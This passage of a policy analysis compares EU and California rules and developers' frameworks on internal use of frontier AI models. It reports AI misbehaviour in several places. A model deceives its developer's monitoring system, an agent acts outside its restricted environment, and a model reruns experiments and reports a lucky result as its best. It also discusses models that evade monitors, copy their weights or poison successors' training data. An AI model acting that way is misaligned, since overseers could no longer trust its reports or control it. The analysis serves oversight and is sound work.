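A developer can base the trigger points for lighter tests on time, training computation, the stage of development, the tools a model can use, or who has access. For example, it could test a model again before extending access from a small research team to the whole engineering department. The developer must explain its choice of trigger points in its framework, but the chapter does not require a trigger point at the start of internal use. The lighter tests may be automated and need not meet the chapter's standards for rigorous evaluation. The only fixed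 deadline for a first full assessment is the model's release.

Measure 4.2 could restrict internal use more directly. Signatories commit to proceed with the "use" of a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable under criteria set in advance. The listed responses to an unacceptable risk include withholding the model from the market, withdrawing it and adding safeguards, but not stopping staff from using it. Still, signatories must make the risks acceptable before proceeding, and it is hard to see how a company could honour that commitment while its staff kept using the model as before.

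The risks that the Code's signatories must assess fit internal use better than the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 does. Every signatory must consider four risks, including loss of control, which may arise when a model autonomously creates or improves other models. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Signatories can take account of damage that accumulates over several generations of models, whereas SB 53's definition requires the damage to come from a single incident.

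#### What the Model Report contains

The Code addresses internal use most directly in Measure 7.1, which requires signatories to describe the model's past and expected uses, including any work it does to help develop, oversee or evaluate AI models. A developer would have to describe to the AI Office any use of the model to write training data, grade another model's answers or watch for misbehaviour by other AI agents.

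The question covers how the model in the report affected other models. To learn how other models affected it, the AI Office would look at the company's account of how it developed the model, including the training method and data. If an unreleased model generated much of that data, a full account ought to mention it. Signatories may also cover several models in one report if the risk assessment for one makes no sense without the others.

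Other parts of the report add to the picture:

- Measure 7.1 also requires a description of the versions that are on the market or in use, and how their risks and safeguards differ. This should include a helpful-only version available to staff.
- Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify its view that the risks are acceptable, and to explain how it decided to proceed with development, release or use.
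- Measure 7.3 requires a general account of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how more advanced models may differ from current ones.
- Measure 7.5 requires information about any material change in the risk landscape, such as a new architecture that is much more capable or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow.

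The plans for the next six months may be the AI Office's best regular source of information about models the public has not seen. But the plans need only be high-level, and under the chapter, information about future developments is subject to change.

#### When the report is due

Signatories must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. They may take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they send an interim report without delay. The interim report has to cover only Measures 7.2 and 7.5, so a developer can submit the specific description of internal use required by Measure 7.1 up to about three weeks after release.

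A developer must update its report if something seriously weakens the case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include a material change in how the developer uses the model, new capabilities, a serious incident, or a near miss. If a developer first used a model to answer customers' questions and then let it run training experiments without supervision, it would probably have to update the report even if the public product stayed the same.

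For its most capable models on the market, a developer must also update the report at least every six months. The developer can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one the chapter accepts as a reference. The six-month rule doesn't mention more capable models that remain inside the company.

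#### Security against insiders

The security commitments depend less on whether a model is released. Signatories must protect a model throughout its life unless it is less capable than one that anyone can download. The chapter defines insider threats to include AI models as well as employees, so a model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company counts as an insider threat, as does a researcher who steals them.

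Under the measures in Appendix 4, companies keep a register of every device that stores the weights, limit access to the people and software that need it, and review those permissions at least every six months. They run background checks on staff and contractors who could read or alter unreleased weights. To guard against threats from the models themselves, they isolate the models in sandboxes and check training data for signs of tampering. A signatory can substitute other measures that achieve the same aims but must justify them in the Model Report. Until the AI Office receives that report, it relies mainly on the general description in the framework, unless it asks for more.

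### Models that never reach the general public

#### Internal use without release

If a developer signs the Code, trains a model with systemic risk and gives it only to its own staff, then under the chapter's wording it should test the model, judge whether the risks of using it are acceptable and protect the weights. If the developer already has other models on the EU market, its framework should also take the internal model into account.

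Whether internal use requires a Model Report depends on the dispute over whether that use counts as placing a model on the market. The report is due before a developer places a model on the market. If the model's internal work is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights in the Union, the use probably does not count, so it does not require a report. If it does count, the report is due before internal use begins. Pistillo's reading would therefore bring the first report forward by months for some models and require reports on others that would otherwise never have one.

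#### Release to selected partners

A developer that gives a model to a few outside companies has a weaker case for staying out of scope. The Act's definition of making a model available sets no minimum number of customers, and a free trial can count. Giving access to one commercial partner in the EU would probably bring the model into scope. If all the partners are elsewhere, the developer can argue that the model hasn't reached the EU market, and Orrick reads the guidelines as tying the duties to the first time a model becomes available there. The developer might also describe the partners' work as testing before release, though that argument becomes less convincing once they rely on the model to protect their own systems.

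Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cybersecurity partners. The AI Office does not appear to have said publicly whether this placed the model on the EU market. The answer would depend partly on which partners used it and where.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, dealt with Anthropic about access to two Mythos models, but this does not show how the AI Office classifies either one. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Cisco and some other early testers had kept the preview after a US export order shut down other versions, while ENISA was cut off. By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also released only to a limited group, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

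If Anthropic placed Mythos Preview on the EU market when it announced the model on 7 April, its Model Report was due that day, six weeks after staff first had access. With the longest permitted delay, the full report would have been due on 28 April.

### What the AI Office can enforce

For the first year that the duties applied, the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them. It has had that power since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

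The AI Office has few people for this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. A year earlier, the chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit.

The AI Office's first known step was to request information from OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the two companies over the summer's break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the request covered security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used". The office had judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews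 report.

*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip into January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still "currently assessing" the companies' replies on 6 December. The requests do not settle the dispute over scope, because both companies also have models on the EU market and the AI Office can ask about those. A formal case over a model that OpenAI never released would be much harder to pursue without taking a position on scope.

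### How the EU duties compare with California's

| | California: internal-use summary | EU: Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, whether or not the developer releases the model | Placing a model on the EU market, which may include some internal use |
| Frequency | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | By release, after material changes, and at least every six months for the most capable models on the market, with exceptions |
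| Content | A summary, with no required fields | A detailed account of the model, its use, test results, risks and safeguards |
| Recipient | OES | AI Office |

California's duty can take effect earlier, but the EU's produces a much more informative document. For example, Northmere, the invented developer from the California timeline, starts using a model internally on 10 January 2026 and releases it on 20 June. OES can receive a first summary on 1 April, but that might be a single paragraph. If Northmere has signed the Code and its 20 June release includes the EU, the AI Office receives a full Model Report by that date, or by 10 July with the permitted delay. If internal use already counts as placing the model on the market, the report is due by 10 January.

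The California and EU rules also differ on the model's deception of Northmere's monitoring system, discovered on 5 May. Northmere must report it to OES by 20 May. Under the Code, an event that harms nobody and breaches no system is probably a near miss at most. A near miss can require a developer to update its Model Report, but Northmere does not yet have one in May.

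## What do developers' published frameworks say about internal use?

California and the EU list the topics that a framework must cover, but each developer sets its own thresholds, approvers and timetable. Under SB 53, the developer must follow the framework it wrote. On internal use, the published frameworks differ most in what prompts a company to assess a model.

### Which frameworks exist

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that no other major AI company had yet detailed its plans for SB 53. The framework sorts model capabilities into tiers for risks including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explicitly mention internal use, but sabotage and loss of control are among the main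 risks when a model works on its developer's own code.

Anthropic also has an older, voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It commits the company to handling any legal requirements that go beyond the policy, or differ from it, in separate documents. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026), which compares several developers' safety documents, reports that version 3.1 of the policy requires Anthropic to produce a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and "certain internal models".

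The legal force of a promise depends partly on which of the two documents contains it. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its frontier AI framework, and Anthropic has named the Frontier Compliance Framework as that document. If Anthropic dropped a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, California's Attorney General would struggle to show that the company had broken its framework. A false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk could still be illegal, wherever it appeared.

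OpenAI followed with its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The document is both the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that the EU's Code of Practice requires. OpenAI has kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

xAI has used one title for two rather different documents. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, declares that it complies with SB 53. Its successor, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June and borrows much of its vocabulary from the Code. Google's current document is version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April.

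METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also have frameworks. The common elements METR found include capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting a planned deployment. But as Anthropic's case shows, a company's best-known safety policy may not be the document it uses to comply with SB 53.

### How easy they are to read

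SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks "clearly and conspicuously" on their websites. Anthropic put its framework on a trust portal, a type of site companies usually use to post security certificates for customers. Within about three weeks, a reader complained online that it was hard to download the document or copy text from it because the portal seemed to display the pages as images. The reader asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to get the file, which it did by monitoring the portal's network traffic until the address of a PDF appeared.

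The reader suspected that Anthropic had disabled downloading of its framework on purpose, though the portal's standard settings could also explain it. The restriction probably did not break the law, since anyone could still read the framework on screen, but it made the text harder to search, quote and compare with later versions. OpenAI, Google and xAI publish their frameworks as ordinary PDF files.

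Readers also need to know when a framework changes. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog and explain its reasons within 30 days of a material update, as SB 53 requires. Anthropic keeps a public page with earlier versions of its voluntary policy and a list of changes, as Samadi describes. Google issued version 3.1 without a press release, unlike its earlier versions, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Substack analysis. Google did add a note about the update to its announcement of version 3.0 from the previous September.

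### How the frameworks compare

The table draws on both of Anthropic's documents and on xAI's June version.

| Developer | What prompts an assessment of internal use | Capability threshold | Who approves | A model circumventing oversight | Schedule for reporting to OES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The voluntary policy's Risk Reports, every three to six months, cover certain internal models | Tiers for each risk in the compliance framework | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve Risk Reports | The compliance framework covers sabotage and loss of control | Anthropic's public summaries of the compliance framework mention none |
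| Google DeepMind | Large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities | Critical capability levels | Google, with limited outside accountability | Version 3.1 treats misalignment and AI research as one area of risk | None in version 3.0, which came out a week before SB 53 became law |
| OpenAI | "In some cases", the risk that a model circumvents oversight | Three tiers for loss of control, mostly exploratory | No named approver for internal use; an internal advisory group makes recommendations | The tiers describe models that can evade monitoring | None; the framework doesn't mention OES |
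| xAI | A full assessment at least once a year; xAI may run smaller tests if a model's use in its systems materially increases risk | No figures or defined tiers in the chapter on managing risk | The section on accepting risk names nobody | Training against deception, and tests of AI agents in sandboxes | The section on incidents mentions only "relevant authorities" |

OpenAI's framework does not mention the separate internal-use summaries for OES. Its chapter on reporting covers Model Reports for the EU, which OpenAI equates with California's transparency reports. OpenAI can legally leave out its schedule for the summaries, because a developer can give that schedule to OES privately.

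#### OpenAI covers internal use only for some risks

OpenAI's assessment process applies to models that it has released and "in some cases" to internal models, for risks that result from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The framework doesn't specify which cases. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risk from internal use generally, including circumvention of oversight, but OpenAI's process in effect covers only circumvention.

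An employee might, for instance, use a helpful-only model to plan a biological attack. This is a risk from internal use, even though the model hasn't circumvented anything. The measures in OpenAI's security chapter would help somewhat, since they include screening and training staff and monitoring for unusual activity. However, the chapter is mainly about protecting assets such as model weights and customer data, and it doesn't describe how OpenAI would assess what an employee could do with the model.

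OpenAI has named only one of its two frameworks as its framework under SB 53. It might reply that the two "together describe" its practices, so a reader should not expect to find everything in one of them. That is a reasonable account of how the company works, but naming only one makes it less convincing as an answer to the law.

The framework also doesn't specify who at OpenAI approves a model for "continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, helps inform the written justification. According to Samadi, for launches covered by the Preparedness Framework, the group assesses the remaining risk and the company's leadership makes the final decision. If the risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards, but the framework contains no similar commitment to stop staff from using it.

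#### Google looks at capability and scale

Google's framework relies on critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.0 on 22 September 2025. In a passage of the announcement quoted by AI for Less Suffering, a website that collects source excerpts, Google acknowledged that "large-scale internal deployments can also pose risk" once a model has advanced abilities in machine learning research. It therefore extended its existing approach to misalignment to cover these deployments. When a model reaches a critical level, the framework calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

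Google directs this attention to the models most likely to affect their successors, and it accepts that a model can be dangerous before release. But a company can't know that a model has reached a critical level until it tests the model, and staff may already be using it by then. The framework tries to address this with early-warning tests and alert thresholds below the critical levels. The term "large-scale" is also open to interpretation, like "extensively" in SB 53.

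The four companies could respond differently to the same change in internal use. Suppose engineers first let a model suggest code, then let it make changes without approval, and two months later let it start training runs. The model stays the same throughout.

Google's approach would apply if the model had reached a critical level for AI research and enough staff were using it. OpenAI would have to decide whether the new permissions raised a risk of circumventing oversight. xAI could run extra tests because the model's use had become riskier, although its framework states only that it "may" do so. Anthropic's voluntary policy sets a regular schedule for Risk Reports, and the next one could describe the new permissions if it covered the model. That report would be due even if nobody had noticed the change, but it could come months later.

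#### Few thresholds apply clearly to internal use

OpenAI defines its three tiers for loss of control by what a model can do. A model in the second tier does complex work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several ways of detecting misbehaviour, including monitoring of its written reasoning. For example, it might insert a flaw into software and hide it well enough to survive expert review. In the third tier, a model outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

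OpenAI's tiers usefully describe the danger inside a company, where a model may be writing the code that monitors it. But OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except for risks related to self-improvement. The framework also doesn't specify which internal safeguards each tier requires, so a reader can't tell whether a second-tier model could start training runs without a person's approval.

The Preparedness Framework links capability levels to safeguards. By Samadi's account, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Whether a "High" model needs them before internal use therefore depends on whether internal use counts as deployment. OpenAI called it "internal deployment" in its account of how it manages frontier risk, which suggests that it does, but SB 53 defines deployment as giving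 a model to outsiders.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI "have weak teeth". It found that they had become fuller as legal deadlines approached, but sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. On internal use, OpenAI's and xAI's documents support the criticisms about thresholds and authority. However, xAI's first framework shows that quantitative thresholds alone would not solve the problem.

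### What changed during 2026

#### xAI dropped its numbers and added "use"

xAI's December framework gave two numerical tests for deploying a system. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. The second limit was remarkably generous, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

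Neither number appears in the section on accepting risk in xAI's June framework. That section refers instead to "risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but the chapter doesn't define any tiers. OpenAI's framework, published a month earlier, uses the same words to refer to tiers that it does define. Two consecutive sentences in the companies' sections on accepting risk are identical.

The old tests applied only to deployment, so removing them did little to change the rules for internal use. The new version added a more relevant condition, that xAI "will only proceed with" developing, releasing or using a model if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The December version had no such condition on use in its sections on malicious use and loss of control. That version listed "internal AI usage" among the information xAI might publish, and gave the share of the company's code written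 by its models as a possible measure.

Under its June framework, xAI performs the relevant evaluations before "wider deployment" and requires them for public release. If staff use a model for weeks before those evaluations, xAI needs some other basis for judging that use acceptable. xAI also promises a full assessment at least once a year, whereas the Code's usual interval for updating reports on the most capable models on the market is six months. xAI could meet the shorter interval by testing more often than it promises.

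On paper, xAI's security against insiders improved. The December version of its framework aimed to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. The June version also covers insider threats, state-sponsored groups and more sophisticated non-state attackers.

#### Google and Anthropic revised theirs too

Version 3.1 of Google's framework added "tracked capability levels", a new kind of threshold to help the company spot and evaluate risks. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considered this and a stricter security standard improvements, but found the new section on governance thin. Version 3.1 also merged the risks from misaligned models with those from AI research. This makes sense for internal use, because a model that helps build its successor has the most opportunity to sabotage it.

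Anthropic revised its voluntary policy several times. Samadi reports that version 3.2 gave a stronger role in outside reviews to the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects board members. Version 3.3, effective from 26 May, changed the rules for updating risk findings between regular reports, among other things.

The contents of the Frontier Compliance Framework may also have changed. Anthropic's December announcement did not list harmful manipulation among the risks the framework covers, but the company's Transparency Hub did by 23 July 2026. The Code requires every signatory to consider manipulation, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. Anthropic may have extended the framework to satisfy the EU, or it may have only described it more fully.

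### Promises, descriptions and borrowed wording

A framework is a legal document in California, so its wording affects what the Attorney General could enforce. Three quotations show the range of wording that developers use.

xAI's statement that it "will only proceed with" using a model if the risks are acceptable is a commitment. It tells the company what not to do. If xAI's own assessment found the risk of internal use unacceptable and staff carried on regardless, the company would have broken its word.

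OpenAI describes its practice in its security chapter: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." Restricted egress means the model can't freely send data out of its environment. The sentence isn't a commitment to continue this practice, and "by default" allows exceptions. Still, if OpenAI ran most internal models without these restrictions and left the sentence in place, it might be in trouble for breaching its framework or for making a misleading statement.

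The phrase "circumventing oversight mechanisms" in OpenAI's introduction comes from SB 53, which shows that OpenAI knows what the statute covers. The passage might satisfy a lawyer checking that the framework mentions every required topic, but it gives outsiders almost no information about how OpenAI manages the risk.

xAI's commitment closely follows Measure 4.2 of the EU's voluntary Code. But if xAI still uses the document containing it as its framework under SB 53, the commitment became enforceable in California when xAI adopted it, and the Attorney General could in principle sue xAI for breaking it. It would be hard to prove that xAI considered a risk unacceptable and went ahead anyway, especially without numerical criteria.

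Companies can avoid most of this exposure by writing that they "may" do something instead of that they will. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or believes that a model's risks have changed. xAI uses similar language. Neither company would clearly violate these statements if it ran no such tests.

### METR's specimen framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a more specific document could look like. METR wrote it from the point of view of a fictional AI company and put it in the public domain, so any developer can copy it. No company has to follow it, and METR does not present it as an ideal policy. METR warns that it may not fully comply with the rules and probably would not reduce risks to acceptable levels.

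The first version, from April 2025, followed a draft of the Code, and METR updated it in August to match the final text. On 18 November, after SB 53 became law, METR published a version that covers both sets of rules. It labels passages as coming from the EU rules, SB 53 or elsewhere, and adds a separate section on "Internal use risk reports".

#### One report for two regulators

Under that section, the company reports every three months on catastrophic risk from internal use of all its frontier models, and sends the report to both OES and the AI Office. The report covers both released and unreleased models, which avoids the uncertainty over what SB 53 means by "internal use". It also covers models in early development that the company expects to reach the frontier.

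SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary should contain, so METR offers an outline. The report would deal with theft of models, misuse by employees, models that pursue unintended goals, and very rapid progress in AI research. It would include:

- how many staff, in which teams, can use each unreleased model, its helpful-only versions or the servers that hold its weights;
- the tasks that models perform, their sensitive permissions and the controls on their work;
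- the share of the company's computing power that goes to projects kept secret from most of its own staff;
- misbehaviour that the company has seen, including behaviour it trained away before release;
- how well its monitoring detects hidden reasoning, deliberate underperformance and sabotaged code;
- whether it expects progress over the next three months to be at least twice as fast as the recent average.

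Several of these would help a regulator check the developer's conclusion. If a developer stated that the risk of sabotage is low because its monitors work well, METR's outline would also require it to provide evidence from tests of those monitors and list any failures. Outside reviewers would see the unredacted report and the planned redactions, so they could object if the developer was hiding something without good reason.

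The specimen is also clearer about when to test a model. The company would run at least light tests before giving a model to new teams, adding tools or using it for "significant internal operations", and whenever the effective computing power behind it doubled. In the earlier example, the company would test the model before letting it change code without approval and again before letting it start training runs. The company would still have to judge which operations are "significant", but it could easily recognise when it was giving another team access.

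METR combines the two regimes' incident rules mostly by listing the events and deadlines from both. The company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, as the Code requires, and 15 days to report that a model deceived it to get around controls, as in SB 53. Each report also states whether the incident was associated with internal use, which only California requires.

#### METR's reading of EU law

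METR's argument for sending the report to the AI Office differs from Pistillo's. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer builds from the same large pre-training run (the first and usually longest stage of training) as one model, from the start of that run onwards. METR argues that if the developer puts one version on the EU market, its duty to assess systemic risk also covers internal versions from the same run.

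This would cover the helpful-only version of a public model, and probably a more capable version that the company has kept for its own staff. It would not cover a model from a new pre-training run that the company never released in any version. For that model, the dispute over whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market would still matter.

Even on METR's reading, the Code does not require a report on internal use every three months. The specimen applies California's three-month schedule to the EU as well. Northmere, the invented developer, starts using a model internally in January and releases it in June. Under this schedule, the AI Office could receive a detailed account by 1 April instead of waiting for the Model Report at release.

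Delaney and colleagues expanded on the idea in an April 2026 guide to internal-use reports. They designed a single format for SB 53, the Code and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. If companies used it, it would save them work and help regulators compare answers.

SB 53 gives developers a reason to hesitate before copying METR's section into their frameworks. A company that did so would have to provide regular reports with far more detail than the statute requires, or risk a penalty. If it left the section out, it could still send OES the same information voluntarily and stop at any time.

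## What have developers told the public about models they use internally?

The frameworks describe how companies plan to manage internal use. Outsiders have to learn about particular models from system cards, risk reports and posts on company websites, and developers choose much of what these contain. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each disclosed a fair amount, but about different things.

Charnock and colleagues offer a yardstick for comparing them. They list 15 questions for developers that use models for privileged tasks, such as AI research, and sort the questions into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They expect developers to answer in outline for the public and in detail for regulators or trusted reviewers. If a company won't answer all 15, they would start with these:

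- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

### Capabilities

In this category, Charnock and colleagues ask how an internal model relates to the company's public ones, where it is much more capable than they are, and how it scores on tests of AI research skill. They also ask how much of the computing power the company uses to run models goes to internal ones. A model can often do better if it computes for longer on each problem, so a company with plenty of computing power may get better results from a model than its customers can.

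Some of these answers could help competitors, for instance by revealing a new training run well before release. Rivals that learn of a large shift of computing power towards internal use might also speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers delay publishing some details and give normalised figures for computing power.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, compares the model with Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's best public model. In one test, Mythos Preview made a language-model training task run about 52 times faster on average, while Opus 4.6 made it run 34 times faster. Anthropic considers a speed-up of more than four times equivalent to four to eight hours of human work.

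Anthropic can no longer use these tests to show that a model is below its threshold for automated AI research, because its recent models all score too high on them. To reach the threshold, a model must roughly speed up AI progress enough to fit two years of it into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached it, mainly because staff had used the model extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing researchers. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this qualitative judgement, which Anthropic held with less confidence than for any earlier model. Outsiders can't repeat the six weeks of observing the model at work, though they can read the test scores.

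Anthropic later published a system card that compares Mythos 5, which it released only to a limited group, with Fable 5. Anthropic found Mythos 5 only modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, but far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. When Fable 5's filters detect a cyber task, they route it to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on these tasks. This is the kind of comparison Charnock and colleagues want, since it shows which abilities the safeguards hold back.

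OpenAI has publicly described some abilities of its unreleased models. In May 2026, it announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's Preparedness Framework. That level requires safeguards during development, so the disclosure is relevant to internal use.

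Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October, when it released the model. The report assesses AI research and loss of control separately. On research, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration". The qualification "end-to-end" matters because a model could greatly speed up one step, such as writing code, without much affecting the time a whole project takes.

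### Usage

The questions on usage cover the tasks models perform, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work on the training process is reviewed by people. The answers would show how far an error or act of sabotage could spread. They might also reveal a company's methods to competitors or embarrass the company. Charnock and colleagues think high-level summaries would mostly avoid revealing those methods. They concede that no format can stop a regulator from finding a company's practices worrying, but argue that the company is better off discovering the problem early.

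Anthropic answered many of these questions in a second document published on 7 April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Staff used Mythos Preview widely for research, model training, security and work on safeguards. Its tasks included coding and generating data, sometimes without frequent human involvement. It could do many jobs that would take a human specialist hours or days, though not completely reliably.

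The model had no permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic acknowledged that the model had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions considered in the assessment, including poisoning the training data of later models and copying itself outside the company. Anthropic's conclusion that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models" therefore depended on evidence about the model's behaviour and on the company's monitoring and security.

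Staff reported the fourfold productivity gain mentioned earlier, but Anthropic warned in the system card against equating productivity with the pace of progress. It expected progress to double only if productivity much more than doubled, because additional research effort brings diminishing returns.

Waiting time also limits the gain. Suppose a researcher spends two days writing code for an experiment and six days waiting for the results. If a model makes the coding four times faster, the experiment takes six and a half days instead of eight, a saving of about 19%. The saving at Anthropic would depend on how its staff divide their time and what they count as productivity.

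The results of a separate survey of 18 staff were more modest. Only one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another four saw a 50% chance that it could do so after three months of improvements to the software around it. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall if it asked follow-up questions. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions, but respondents' complaints about the model's judgement and how it checked its own work are consistent with the examples Anthropic published.

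In one example, an employee asked the model to make some code run faster. After improving the code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded an unusually fast result as its "new best", although it had listed a slower figure in its notes as the stable one. A hurried researcher could easily have accepted the faster figure. Readers learn more about the risks of relying on the model from examples like this than from an average productivity figure.

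OpenAI's best-known statement about usage is much shorter. When the company introduced GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026, it said its researchers "used Codex to monitor and debug the training run" for Codex releases. This confirms that OpenAI's models help build their successors, which is one of the main reasons for concern about internal use. The statement omits how much the model could do without approval and who checked its fixes.

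In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google says that AI has automated some parts of AI research but that "humans remain involved". That could describe an engineer who approves every change or a manager who reads a weekly summary. Charnock and colleagues ask developers to report the share of changes that an expert reviews, which would distinguish between the two. They accept, however, that this figure could expose weak oversight and might be better suited to confidential reports.

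### Safety mitigations

In this category, Charnock and colleagues ask what safeguards a company applies to its internal models, how it has tried to defeat those safeguards, and how the models score on tests for misbehaviour. They say a company can usually describe safely how it trains a model to behave well, but details of how its monitoring systems are designed could help someone evade them. For monitoring, they recommend a general public description and a fuller account for trusted outsiders.

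Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed wide internal use of Mythos Preview for a 24-hour alignment review, the first time it had done so. Early signs in training had suggested that the model would be very capable, and the company wanted some assurance that it wouldn't damage internal systems. The model passed, and staff received an early version.

The review missed important problems. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic acknowledged the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use. Long tasks on networked systems were especially hard to test in advance. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model, so Anthropic's staff were working with versions that behaved worse than the final one, which had undergone more training.

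Anthropic also disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It judged the errors tolerable for this model but thought the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable ones.

OpenAI's disclosures about internal use have become more detailed. By March 2026, it had published an account of how it monitors internal coding agents. The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitoring system had found cases of misbehaviour that would probably have gone unnoticed. But OpenAI said it couldn't confidently measure how many cases the system missed in real work, so the cases it found show that the monitoring is useful but don't establish how safe internal use is.

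On 20 July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described internal use of the model behind the geometry result. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, it behaved in unwanted ways, including acting outside its restricted environment. Existing tests had not caught these behaviors, and OpenAI paused access.

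OpenAI then built new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added monitoring that evaluates whole sequences of actions instead of each action separately. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and it judged the remaining cases low in severity. It gave no figures for either result.

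An OpenAI employee who posts as roon described the paused model as a well-loved system and saw its removal as a good sign for safety, since it came despite the loss of "internal acceleration". The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, also welcomed the decision but was worried that such a step should count as good news. He warned that OpenAI would be "sitting on a time bomb" if it used each incident to patch only the immediate problem and not its cause.

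In its November account of how it manages frontier risk, OpenAI described safeguards for models that hadn't yet reached most staff. It trains them without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. The company can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, devotes a section to monitoring internal use and explains the limits of each method.

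Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on "AI control", meaning safeguards designed to work even if a model tries to misbehave. The report's alignment assessment covers cheating, overreach and specification gaming, in which a model meets the literal terms of a task without doing what was intended.

### Governance

The last category covers who may use a model, which uses the company forbids, how staff can raise concerns, and how the company responds to problems and updates its rules. Charnock and colleagues say that if a company has to publish what it finds about its own governance, it may look less carefully. Publication could also let a company excuse weak practices by pointing to a competitor's weaker ones. To address this, they propose publishing only an outline and allowing outside reviewers to keep their findings confidential.

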